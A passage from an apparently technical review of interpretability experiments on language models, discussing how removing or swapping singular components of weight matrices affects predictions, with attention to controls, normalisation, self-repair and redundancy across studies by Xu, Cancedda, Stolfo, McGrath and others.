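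If the effect depends on a few plausible tokens, it should disappear when the probability is spread over many. Xu tested this by dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax, so that a larger T gives a flatter distribution. At T = 0.5, removing the bottom band changed the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At T = 8, the ratio was only 0.09 to 0.30, about the same as the ratio of the logit distances. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across documents, because the state and the removal stay the same and only the concentration of the probabilities changes.

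In another experiment, Xu replaced a document's bottom-band part with that of a donor document whose top token was the recipient's second choice. In nine of the ten models, the swap moved the odds between the recipient's top two candidates towards the donor's odds, closing a median of 15 to 54 percent more of the gap than random swaps of the same length. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13 percent, with an interval that included zero. The transfer was no larger than expected from the band's share of w₁ − w₂. The band therefore carries part of the choice between the candidates, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it is reserved for that choice. Randomly chosen donors produced no such transfer because they gave the recipient's candidates almost no probability.

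Xu tentatively explains why training would put these distinctions at the bottom of the spectrum. In simplified models, the weights that rule out tokens that never occur in a context keep growing, while the weights that set the odds among plausible tokens settle at a finite size. The two-input example from Chen and colleagues behaves the same way. The measurements fit what this explanation predicts for the bottom of the spectrum, but they don't establish that the top directions mainly rule out implausible tokens.

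### Total effect and effect per unit

In nine of the ten models, removing the top band of the unembedding raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band, by 0.96 to 1.75 compared with 0.17 to 1.23. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 0.60 for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom one. Removing the top band does its damage by moving the logits a long way, and per unit of logit distance it had only 0.4 to 2.4 times the effect of removing random directions. The top band therefore usually ranks first by total damage, while the bottom band ranks first by damage per unit of logit distance. Someone deciding what to delete needs the total, but the ratio is more useful for checking whether logit distance is a good proxy for importance.

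Xu removed 5, 10 and 20 percent of the unembedding's directions without retraining. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones, in every model and at every level. At 20 percent, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24. Part of this difference comes from the size of the change. The comparisons match only the number of directions removed, and in most of the models the final states vary more along the directions with the smallest singular values than along random ones.

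Ranking the same directions by the average Fisher term for removing each one avoided the problem. Removing 20 percent of the directions this way raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random deletion did. The two rankings chose quite different directions, overlapping by at most 27 percent. Whitening, which accounts for how the states vary but ignores the token probabilities, did better still in most models. The problem comes from ranking by singular value alone, and measuring the inputs is enough to correct most of it.

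### Changing the controls, the basis and the normalisation

The bottom band looks more important when the random changes keep their natural length instead of the matched length. It then changed the prediction 3.3 to 21 times as much as the controls. In eight models, its change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random ones, so part of the larger ratio is due to size alone. Length also affects the logit comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, where the bottom band moved the logits 1.19 times as far as the controls in squared distance, but only about a quarter as far per unit of squared length.

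To check whether any directions along which the states vary a lot would have a similar effect, Xu removed the directions of largest variance, again 5 percent of the total. In nine models this changed the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of equal length, comparable to the bottom band. But per unit of logit distance, the effect was only 0.4 to 2.5 times that of random directions. High variance can therefore produce a large total effect, but not the unusual effect per unit of logit distance found at the bottom of the spectrum.

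The choice of matrix matters somewhat more. Leaving the learned weights of the final normalisation out of the unembedding rotates the singular vectors. In this basis, Pythia-70M no longer fits the pattern, because removing the bottom band changed its prediction only 0.71 times as much as random changes did. In Qwen3-8B, the average loss excess rose to 3.4, more than in any other comparison.

The Qwen models also have two or three directions in the bottom band with singular values close to zero. These directions account for about 40 percent of the squared length of the band's change but hardly affect the logits. Including them makes the rest of the band look less influential than it is, because the size-matched controls have to be longer to match. Excluding them from both the band and the controls raised the effect on the prediction from 3.5 to 7.7 times random in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to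 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B.

Recomputing the normalisation after the removal made little difference. Across the 56 combinations, the ratio to random was 1.00 to 1.21 times what it was with the scale held fixed. So most of the effect Xu measured reaches the prediction directly through the logits.

### The same band at earlier layers

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied nearly the same 5 percent of directions in Meta's Llama 2 models and found that they do something quite different inside the network. Cancedda expected that a model might use these "dark" directions to carry information over long distances without disturbing the next prediction. Cancedda tested this by setting parts of the residual stream to zero after one layer at a time and measuring the loss on 405 web texts.

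Removing the dark directions after an early layer did much more damage than removing random ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this remained true until about layers 20 to 25 of 40, at least for directions that both the embedding and the unembedding barely amplify. The main reason was that the removal disrupted the attention sink. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so even a head with nothing useful to move must attend to something. Such heads attend mostly to the first token, which acts as the sink. In the same model, the MLP in layer 3 (counting from zero) adds a very long vector to that token's residual stream, almost entirely within the dark directions, and later heads use it to identify the sink. Without this vector, they attend to other tokens and copy in content that doesn't belong there.

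Cancedda found support for this explanation by swapping the dark parts between different texts, position by position, instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text and can't be influenced by later tokens, so its state stayed intact while all the others changed. The loss no longer rose sharply, but it did again when Cancedda deleted the dark part at the first token only. When Cancedda kept the bottom band and removed a different 25 percent of directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

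The result here would depend on the choice between zeroing and mean replacement. The vector at the first token is the same for every text, so it equals its average at that position. Replacing it with that average would leave it unchanged and miss the sink, while zeroing deletes it.

Attention sinks can't explain Xu's result, because no attention layer follows the final hidden state. In every model, exchanging the bottom-band part of that state between documents also raised the loss more than comparable random exchanges. Xu points out that in Cancedda's measurements at the final layers, removing the band did more damage than removing a random subspace of the same rank. The same directions of the residual stream therefore support attention in the early and middle layers and help to choose between candidate tokens at the end, so a claim about what a direction does has to specify the layer.

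### Acting through the normalisation

The bottom directions can also affect the prediction without changing the logits directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer, called *entropy neurons*. A neuron is one entry of the MLP's wide inner vector, and it writes along one fixed direction of the residual stream. Entropy neurons have large output weights but seem to barely change the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen or so of the unembedding's 768 singular values are close to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively along the corresponding directions.

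These neurons work by making the state longer. Suppose the part of the state that determines the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, in directions that the unembedding ignores. The normalisation now divides by the new total length, 5, instead of 3, so every logit shrinks to 60 percent. If two tokens had logits 2 apart, the gap falls to 1.2, and the probability of the leading token falls from 88 to 77 percent. The model is less confident, but the order of the tokens is the same.

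To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss, once with the normalisation scale recomputed (the total effect) and once with the original scale (the direct effect). The choice of scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. According to Xu's summary, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect goes through the scale in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and about 40 percent in Pythia.

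In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing LayerNorm's variable scale with a constant, layer by layer. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as before, but their entropy neurons had become inactive, which is further evidence that these neurons depend on the scale.

Stolfo and colleagues call the bottom directions an "effective null space", while Xu found that they affect the prediction directly, but the two results concern different groups of directions. Stolfo and colleagues used the last 12 of 768 directions in GPT-2 Small and the last 40 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, or 1 to 2 percent of the total. Xu's band holds 5 percent, and its mean squared singular value is small but well above zero, at about a third of the average over all directions. The Qwen results suggest that both descriptions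 can be right within a single band, since the few near-zero directions had almost no effect and the rest had an even larger effect without them.

An average can also hide the effects of entropy neurons. They raise the loss slightly on correct predictions, because they lower the model's confidence, but they prevent a very large loss on confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the activation of one such neuron in GPT-2 Small from rising above its usual level on repeated text, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70 percent. A test that only recorded the top token would miss most of these effects.

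### Top tokens and accuracy that hardly change

Two other studies removed the unembedding's smallest directions and concluded that little had changed. In *HARP*, a method for detecting false answers, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) split the final hidden state into a "semantic" part, which determines the next token, and a "reasoning" part, the bottom 5 percent of directions, which the unembedding discards. When they removed the reasoning part, the tokens the model had generated kept their top rankings. They also trained a small classifier on the reasoning part alone, and it detected false answers better than classifiers trained on random directions. As with any probe, this shows that the reasoning part contains information about whether an answer is false, but not that the model uses it.

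Token rankings are a coarse measure of how much a removal changes the output, because they can miss large changes in probability and register trivial ones. If a removal changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the top token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.046, and the loss rises by 0.29 when the first token is correct. If another removal changes 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19 to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is 0.00025, nearly 200 times smaller.

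The measure explains only part of the disagreement, though. Xu repeated HARP's removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models Hu and colleagues used, but on web text instead of questions and answers. The original top token stayed first in 47 percent of documents, compared with 68 percent after random removals of the same length, so the removal did noticeable damage on this text even when measured by the top token. The prompts or the scoring method must also contribute to the disagreement, but Xu's test can't separate the two.

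In the two Qwen3 models, HARP's removal typically lowered the rank of the original top token much further than random removals did, although it left that token first slightly more often. The token's median rank fell to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals. It stayed first in 15 to 16 percent of documents after HARP's removal and in 5 to 13 percent after random removals. Both kinds of removal were very large changes in these models.

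*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) examined how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. According to Xu, accuracy was largely unchanged after the smallest 5 to 15 percent of singular values were removed. The loss may still have risen, as it did in GPT-J's gender task even though accuracy improved. The result also fits Xu's finding that the median document hardly changes, if most of the questions resemble that document. Measuring the KL divergence on each question of the same benchmark, with random removals of equal length for comparison, would show whether the predictions stayed the same or only the chosen answers did.

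## Testing single directions on particular tasks

Removing a whole band tests how much a group of components matters for prediction in general. Some researchers claim more narrowly that one or a few components help produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing the word "fire" or the pronoun "she". To test this, they need to predict what will change when they remove or alter those components, and rule out other explanations for the change.

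### Deleting the "fire" component

Millidge and Black took their predictions from their lists of top-scoring tokens. In the W_O W_V product of one late head in GPT-2 Medium, separate components had lists about cold, water and dogs. Each component has two lists, one for its write direction u and one for −u, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the component unchanged. The component pushes the model towards tokens in the u list when v · x is positive and towards those in the −u list when v · x is negative. Sometimes the two lists have opposite themes, such as fire and ice.

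Readable lists are common, at least among the top components. Millidge and Black used GPT-3 to label the top 30 components of the MLP matrices in three GPT-2 models. The share with a recognisable theme was typically 40 to 50 percent in early blocks and 80 to 90 percent in late ones. These figures are rough because GPT-3 tended to report themes that weren't there, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

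In the deletion test, the model received a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word, and a component with a fire-related token list was removed from a single late head. The log-probability of "fire" fell much further than when other components of the same head were removed. Removing a component with an ice-related list made "fire" more likely. This result is harder to interpret because probabilities add up to one, so making "ice" less likely makes other words more likely even if the component never acted on "fire". Comparing the two words' logits would show whether it did.

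The deletions had the predicted effect on related words, but they rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge attributed this to many layers doing similar processing, so the model can still get the word from elsewhere. Later layers may also compensate for the loss. Removing all the fire-related components together would show whether redundancy is the reason, but the larger edit would need a larger control.

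### What makes a test specific

Removing a component that is specific to one behaviour should damage that behaviour much more than others. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by 0.30 on prompts that call for "fire" and by 0.02 on ordinary text. The component may be specific to "fire", or the fire prompts may be fragile. Removing an unrelated component with an equally long output helps distinguish these explanations. If that raises the loss by 0.25 on the same prompts, almost any edit of this size would have done similar damage. If it raises the loss by only 0.04, fragility can't explain the difference between the fire prompts and ordinary text.

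Ordinary text seldom mentions fire, so removing a component that helps with every word about heat or weather could also appear harmless there. A harder test uses prompts of the same form that call for "smoke", "ice" or "bread". Removing a component for heat should affect some of these predictions, while removing one specific to "fire" should affect almost none.

Millidge and Black's comparison with other components of the same head is a useful control because it keeps the layer and the type of edit the same. But it doesn't match the size of the edit, since components differ in both singular value and input. The fire component probably has an unusually large output on a fire prompt. That may be how the component works, but a size-matched control is still needed to show that the direction of its output matters as well as the size.

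Altering a component allows a more precise prediction than deleting it. Many kinds of damage make the right answer less likely, so a drop in the probability of "fire" is weak evidence about what the component represents. An experimenter could instead give the component the value it has on a prompt about ice. If "ice" then becomes more likely and the probabilities of unrelated words hardly change, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely favour one particular wrong answer.

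### Direct contributions and total effects

A component adds σ(v · x)u to the residual stream. If no later layer responded to this addition, and the final normalisation stayed fixed, it would add

σ (v · x) (w · u)

to the logit of a token with unembedding row w. This is the component's direct contribution. Its total effect also includes everything that later layers do differently because of it. The word lists rank tokens by w · u alone, so they describe direct contributions, and only for positive inputs.

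Direct contributions are quick to calculate because they don't require rerunning the model without the component. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) find the important components of GPT-2's MLPs by measuring each one's direct contribution to the prediction. They call each component a detector–effector unit, in which the read direction detects a pattern in the input and the write direction contributes the corresponding output. They report that the method is orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activations.

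Xue and Andrzejak call these contributions causal, which is accurate for the direct path. But removing a component with a high score might not change the prediction, since a later layer might cancel its output or other components might supply the same answer. For example, a component might directly add 0.5 to the logit of "fire", while a later MLP responds to the component's output by subtracting 0.4. Removing the component would also remove that subtraction, so the logit would fall by only 0.1.

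Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well word lists predict total effects in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They didn't remove anything. Instead, they added a fixed amount of a write direction to the residual stream and averaged the change in the next-token logits over up to eight texts. Then they calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the scores behind the word list:

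| Layers (counting from 0) | MLP write directions | Attention write directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (the last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

A word list is almost useless for predicting what a component does to the output in the early MLPs, and only moderately useful in late layers. The close agreement between word list and effect in the last layer probably has little to do with singular vectors, because a random direction added there would also reach the unembedding almost unchanged. Adding random directions at every layer would show whether word lists predict the effects of singular vectors any better than those of random directions.

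Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but the standard was low. The steering test covered only the 52 matrices that write to the residual stream, and those in the first six layers couldn't fail it. The rest needed a rank correlation of only 0.05, or about two shared tokens among the top twenty. The software also tried several settings for some matrices and kept the best passing result.

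The singular vectors in this study come from blocks of columns, or tiles, rather than from whole matrices. Manvi and Tajreen argue that tiles are better because their write directions hold more of the layer's output. In the MLP of layer 12, an average tile direction held about 12 percent of the output's squared length, compared with 1.5 percent for a direction from the whole matrix. But the 36 whole-matrix directions used by default are at right angles, so their shares can't add up to more than 100 percent, or average more than 2.8 percent. The shares of the 36 tile directions add up to over 400 percent, which is possible only if many of them point in nearly the same direction. This would be a problem in a removal test, because deleting a component from one tile would leave almost the same write direction in the others.

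### Signals from one head to another

Some components have a large total effect but no direct contribution, because they influence where a later head attends. According to *Beyond Components*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick showed in *Talking Heads* (2024) that attention heads communicate through specific directions in the residual stream, defined by the singular vectors of their value matrices. Each direction is a low-rank channel that one head writes to and a later head reads from.

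Suppose an earlier head has added cu to the stream at the current position, where c = σ(v · x). Ignoring normalisation, this changes a later head's score for an earlier token t by

(c / √d) Σⱼ τⱼ (aⱼ · u)(bⱼ · t).

Here d is the width of the head, τⱼ are the singular values of the later head's W_QᵀW_K, and aⱼ and bⱼ are its singular vectors. The vector aⱼ is applied to the current token and bⱼ to the earlier one. If u overlaps with only one of the aⱼ, the signal passes through a single component in each head.

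A standard example of one head influencing another comes from the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, that copy a name from the text, and others that suppress attention to the repeated name. A suppressing component might have c = 4 and a write direction whose overlap with one aⱼ is 0.5. If τⱼ is 6, d is 64, and bⱼ · t is −2 for "John" and 0 for "Mary", the component lowers the score of "John" by 3. If the two names' scores would otherwise be equal, this raises Mary's share of the attention they receive together from 50 to 95 percent.

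In this example, u could be orthogonal to the unembedding rows of both names. A ranking by direct contribution would then put the component at the bottom, even though removing it would leave the model choosing between the names at chance.

An experimenter can test such a channel by editing either head. Removing the component from the earlier head takes the signal away from every later layer. Removing only the matching component from the later head's W_QᵀW_K leaves the signal in the residual stream but stops that head from using it. If both edits move the later head's attention back towards "John", and comparable edits to other components don't, that is good evidence for a channel. Neither edit isolates the channel completely, because the first can also affect other heads that use the signal, and the component removed in the second may also read signals from elsewhere.

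### Training masks to find the components a task needs

Rather than starting with a readable component, one can search for the components that a task needs. In *Beyond Components*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi gave every singular component in GPT-2 Small's heads and MLPs a mask m between 0 and 1. They kept the weights fixed and trained the masks to minimise

KL divergence from the original predictions + λ Σ m.

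The KL term favours masks that preserve the model's behaviour, and the penalty pushes every mask towards zero. In the W_O W_V and MLP matrices, a component with a mask of zero receives its input from a corrupted prompt. In W_QᵀW_K, a mask of zero removes the component instead, because mixing two prompts there could produce misleading attention scores.

They trained separate masks for three tasks. Besides the indirect-object task, there was a pronoun task ("So David is a really great friend, isn't" should lead to "he") and a year task, where the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. On test prompts, the results were:

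| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% and 70% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% and 75% | 86% |
| Year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 33% |

Exact match presumably means agreement with the original model's answer, since it is higher than accuracy in both tasks that report accuracy. The masked model may do better on the year task than its low exact match suggests, because many years are correct and it may have chosen a different correct year from the original model.

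This is a test of sufficiency. For the pronoun task, 3.2 percent of the components are nearly enough to reproduce the model's answers, provided that the others still carry what the normal and corrupted prompts have in common. The selected components preserved the predictions much better than the largest components or random ones did. GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 components by this method's count, so 3.2 percent is still roughly 1,200 of them.

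The model may still use a component whose mask is near zero. If either of two components is enough for the task, the penalty encourages training to keep one and drop the other. Something like this may have happened in one head on the year task. One component gave its highest attention score to the year's last two digits in 91 percent of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Another did so in only 82 percent and had a mask of 1. Removing each separately, and then both together, would show whether they are redundant.

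Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also assign functions to individual components, but the evidence for these is weaker. In one name-mover head, a component gave names positive attention scores, averaging 3.5, and actions such as "went" negative ones, averaging −4.4. The researchers say it separates entities from actions. The scores support this description of what the component responds to on these prompts, but nobody changed that component alone to see whether later layers use the distinction. The researchers say a component in another head favours the indirect object because it gave that token more attention in 54 to 59 percent of cases, but with two names to choose from, chance would give 50 percent. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that the masks don't fully establish each direction's causal role.

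### A readable component that the task ignores

The pronoun task shows that a readable component may not carry the relevant information. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, the top component of head 7 has a singular value of 22 and a word list that begins "herself", "Her" and "her", but its trained mask was 0.00001. Anyone looking for the component that makes the model say "she" would probably have started with this one.

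This is because its input hardly depends on the person's gender: along its read direction, the input averaged 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women. The top component of head 9 in the previous layer has a similar list and a singular value of only 9, but its input averaged −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and its mask was 1.

Multiplying by the singular values shows what two different edits would do. Deleting a component sets its input to zero. Swapping replaces the input with the other group's average. The average change along each component's write direction, where positive values favour feminine words, would be:

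| Component | Delete, men | Delete, women | Swap, men | Swap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, head 7 | −16.7 | −17.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Previous layer, head 9 | +2.5 | −6.0 | +8.5 | −8.5 |

Swapping the last-layer component's input changes almost nothing, which shows that the component pushes the model toward feminine words by nearly the same amount whoever the sentence is about. Deleting it would push the model away from feminine words on every prompt, and accuracy on prompts about women would probably fall. An experimenter who tested only those prompts might wrongly conclude that the component carries information about whether the person is a woman.

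The component may still be important. The rest of the model may rely on its constant push to keep the two pronouns in balance, and deleting it could do real harm. The masks can't detect this kind of importance because the corrupted prompt supplies almost the same constant input, so setting the mask to zero leaves the push in place. The low mask value shows only that the component contributes little to telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

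The masks also reflect effects that measuring only direct contributions would miss. A component in layer 6 with a list of words like "they" and "them" had a mask of 1, although its average output differed between the two groups by only 0.38, slightly less than the 0.42 for the ignored component in the last layer. This may be because five later layers can amplify or reuse what layer 6 writes, whereas only one MLP and the final normalisation follow a head in the last layer.

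### Swapping the pronoun signal

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi then tested the gender components by swapping. They ran the model on 150 prompts about men and 156 about women, and replaced each component's input with the other group's average. Rather than making this change inside the heads, they calculated how it would alter each head's output and added the difference to the final residual stream:

Δ = k σ (a′ − a) u.

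Here a is the component's normal input along its read direction, a′ is the other group's average, and k is an amplification factor. They measured the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one:

| Components swapped | Prompts about | No swap | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | Answers reversed at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender components | men | 2.53 | −1.10 | −3.82 | −11.80 | 83.5% |
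| All gender components | women | 2.84 | 1.01 | −1.73 | −9.87 | 4.7% |
| Masculine only | men | 2.53 | 0.60 | −0.44 | −3.53 | 8.9% |
| Feminine only | women | 2.84 | 2.05 | 0.35 | −4.75 | 2.8% |

*Beyond Components* emphasises the results with strong amplification. At k = 20, swapping all the gender components reversed every answer and moved the logit difference to about −42 for men and −41 for women. These figures show very little about how the model normally works, because the change is twenty times the usual difference between the groups. Any direction that even slightly favours "she" over "he" would reverse the prediction if amplified enough.

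The results at k = 1 are more informative because they use values that the components normally take. The swap reverses 83.5 percent of answers for men but only 4.7 percent for women. This gap is surprising because, on average, the swap for men is the exact reverse of the swap for women, so the two should change the logit difference by about the same amount. The changes are nearly equal between k = 1 and k = 2, at 2.72 and 2.74. But between no swap and k = 1, the logit difference falls by 3.63 for men and only 1.83 for women.

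All four rows show the same discrepancy, an extra shift of about 0.9 towards "she". It doesn't depend on which components the researchers swapped or on the amplification, so the swap itself is unlikely to be the cause. A more natural explanation is that they calculated the edited and unedited logits differently. Without the extra shift, the unamplified swap would leave "he" and "she" almost level in both groups, at −0.2 for men and 0.1 for women.

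This is still a substantial effect. The logit for "he" is normally 2.53 higher than the logit for "she" on prompts about men and 2.84 lower on prompts about women, a gap of 5.37 between the groups. The swap moves the logit difference by about 2.7, or half of that gap. The masculine components account for about 1.0 of this and the feminine ones for 1.7, so their effects add almost exactly. This is expected because no attention layer or MLP comes after the edit. About half of the direct signal that distinguishes the groups therefore seems to pass through these components.

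The change goes in the predicted direction in every case, so this is better evidence about content than a deletion would be. It is harder to tell whether the effect is specific to these components, because none of the four conditions uses a control direction. Moving the final state by the same distance along components without gendered word lists would show how unusual the effect is. Applying the swap to prompts that call for "they" or a person's name would also help, since it should have little effect there.

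The researchers added the change after the last layer, so the experiment measures only the direct effect, including any change to the final normalisation. Several of the swapped components belong to heads in layers 9 and 10, and later heads and MLPs would normally have responded to them. Measuring the total effect would require making the same swap at each head's output and rerunning the later layers. A total effect much smaller than the direct one would mean that later layers normally counteract part of the gender signal, while a larger one would mean that they pass the signal on or strengthen it.

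## How the rest of the network distorts the measured effect

Every layer after an edited matrix receives an altered residual stream, and its response becomes part of the measured effect. Later layers can compensate for the loss, making a useful component look unimportant. They can also fail on the altered input and make a minor component look essential. Most experiments on this problem removed attention heads, whole layers or single activations rather than singular components. But any edit affects later layers only through the residual stream, so the same distortions should occur when singular components are removed, though perhaps to a different degree.

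### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most probable token with the total fall in that logit after the replacement.

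For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the replaced layer's direct contribution. It would have fallen by at least that much if later layers had merely passed the damage on. When the researchers replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. At middle layers, such responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

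That figure combines two mechanisms, which McGrath and colleagues separate with a toy model. A later layer may act as a backup that does the job only when the original part fails. Or it may normally erase part of what the earlier layer wrote, and stop doing so when there is nothing to erase. With made-up numbers for contributions to one logit:

| Case | Earlier part | Later layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
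| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, earlier part removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Erasure, intact model | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, earlier part removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the removal has no total effect and the later layer's contribution rises by 3. The null result is misleading with a backup, because the earlier part normally supplies the answer, but it is correct with erasure, because the earlier part never had a net effect on this logit. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure the later layer's contribution in the intact model as well as the change in it. In Chinchilla, attention layers responded more to removals early in the network, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from MLPs that stopped erasing. The 70 percent figure therefore overstates the amount of backup.

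Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. In Pythia-1B, over a million tokens, later parts of the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads. The amount of self-repair varied too much from token to token for a single percentage to describe a head, and on some tokens removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

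Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation alone, because removing a head's output usually shortens the final hidden state. With S as the scale before the removal and S′ as the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5, and removing that contribution shrinks the scale by about 2 percent, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.50, with the small change in scale offsetting more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that the normalisation offsets 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Freezing the scale, as Xu did, removes this part of the distortion.

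Individual neurons in the last MLP accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron offset 10 percent of a head's direct contribution in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts, so an experimenter can't switch off the same few neurons for every test.

More recent measurements suggest that neighbouring layers routinely cancel each other's output even in unmodified models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer's vector pointed partly against the one before, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Two random vectors of Llama's width typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. The cancellation was absent early in pretraining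 and grew as it continued.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost in proportion to it. When they removed the output completely, the next layer's vector turned to point in the same direction as the missing one, partly replacing it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may be a separate mechanism.

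For small changes, the next layer's response along each direction can be described by a number λ. If an edit changes the stream by Δ along that direction, the next layer adds about λΔ, leaving (1 + λ)Δ. Along the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 wherever the cancellation was present. These values come from a symmetrised version of the layer's response, so real cancellation need not be exact. Two singular components with outputs of equal length can therefore appear to differ greatly in importance: removing one that writes along a direction with λ = −1 has almost no effect one layer later, while the effect of removing one that writes along a direction with λ = 0.5 grows by half. Because the response is nearly linear, the next layer cancels the same share of a small change as of a large one, so testing a smaller component doesn't avoid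 the problem.

Only the GPT-2 and Microsoft Phi families lacked this pattern. Much of the work on single singular components uses GPT-2, so the effect sizes measured there may not be a good guide to those in Llama or Gemma.

To detect compensation, an experimenter can hold the later layers fixed by storing their outputs from a normal run, removing the component, and adding up the stored outputs instead of recomputing them. A large effect with the layers fixed and a small one with them rerun suggests compensation, and recomputing one layer at a time shows where it happens. This check misses components that affect the output only through a later head. For these, path patching, which Rushing and Nanda suggest, works better because the experimenter lets the change reach one chosen later part and keeps it from all the others.

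How much compensation distorts the conclusions depends on the question being asked. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in the measured effects seldom changes which heads a researcher identifies as important. This is less reassuring for singular components, because a matrix may have hundreds with similar effects, and their ranking could easily change if the network compensates for some more than others.

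### Removals that cost nothing alone

Suppose components A and B, from different layers, each add 4 to the residual stream along the same direction when the answer is "Paris". (Two components of the same matrix couldn't do this, because their write directions are at right angles.) A later MLP raises the logit of "Paris" over "Rome" by the sum of the two, up to a maximum of 4. In the intact model, the sum is 8, the logit difference is 4, and "Paris" gets 98 percent of the two words' combined probability. Removing either component alone leaves a sum of 4 and the same logit difference. Removing both reduces the sum and the logit difference to zero, so the two words are equally likely.

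The single effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 4. Formulas based on derivatives would also predict that removing both A and B has no effect. At a sum of 8, small changes in A or B don't change the output, so the gradients and the second-order cross term are all zero.

The opposite error occurs if A writes a signal that only B reads. If removing either one lowers the logit by 4, removing both also lowers it by 4, but the individual effects add up to 8.

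When components are removed one after another, the result depends on the order. In the "Paris" example, an automated search that deletes everything harmless will delete whichever of A and B it tests first, and the other will then be essential. McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while working on this kind of automated search. Averaging over both orders, which gives what game theory calls the Shapley value, would assign each component an effect of 2. This divides the credit fairly, but it no longer describes what happens when either component is missing.

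Removing components together reveals such redundancy, but testing every pair takes a lot of compute. 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and a redundant group may have more than two members. It makes more sense to remove together components from different layers that have similar write directions, or that contribute more when one of the others is missing.

### A few values that hold the computation together

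Removing a singular vector may have a large effect because it damages something that every prediction depends on. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Llama 2 7B has at most four, which appear in two fixed coordinates at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,500, compared with a median of 0.2, and varies by about 5 percent between texts.

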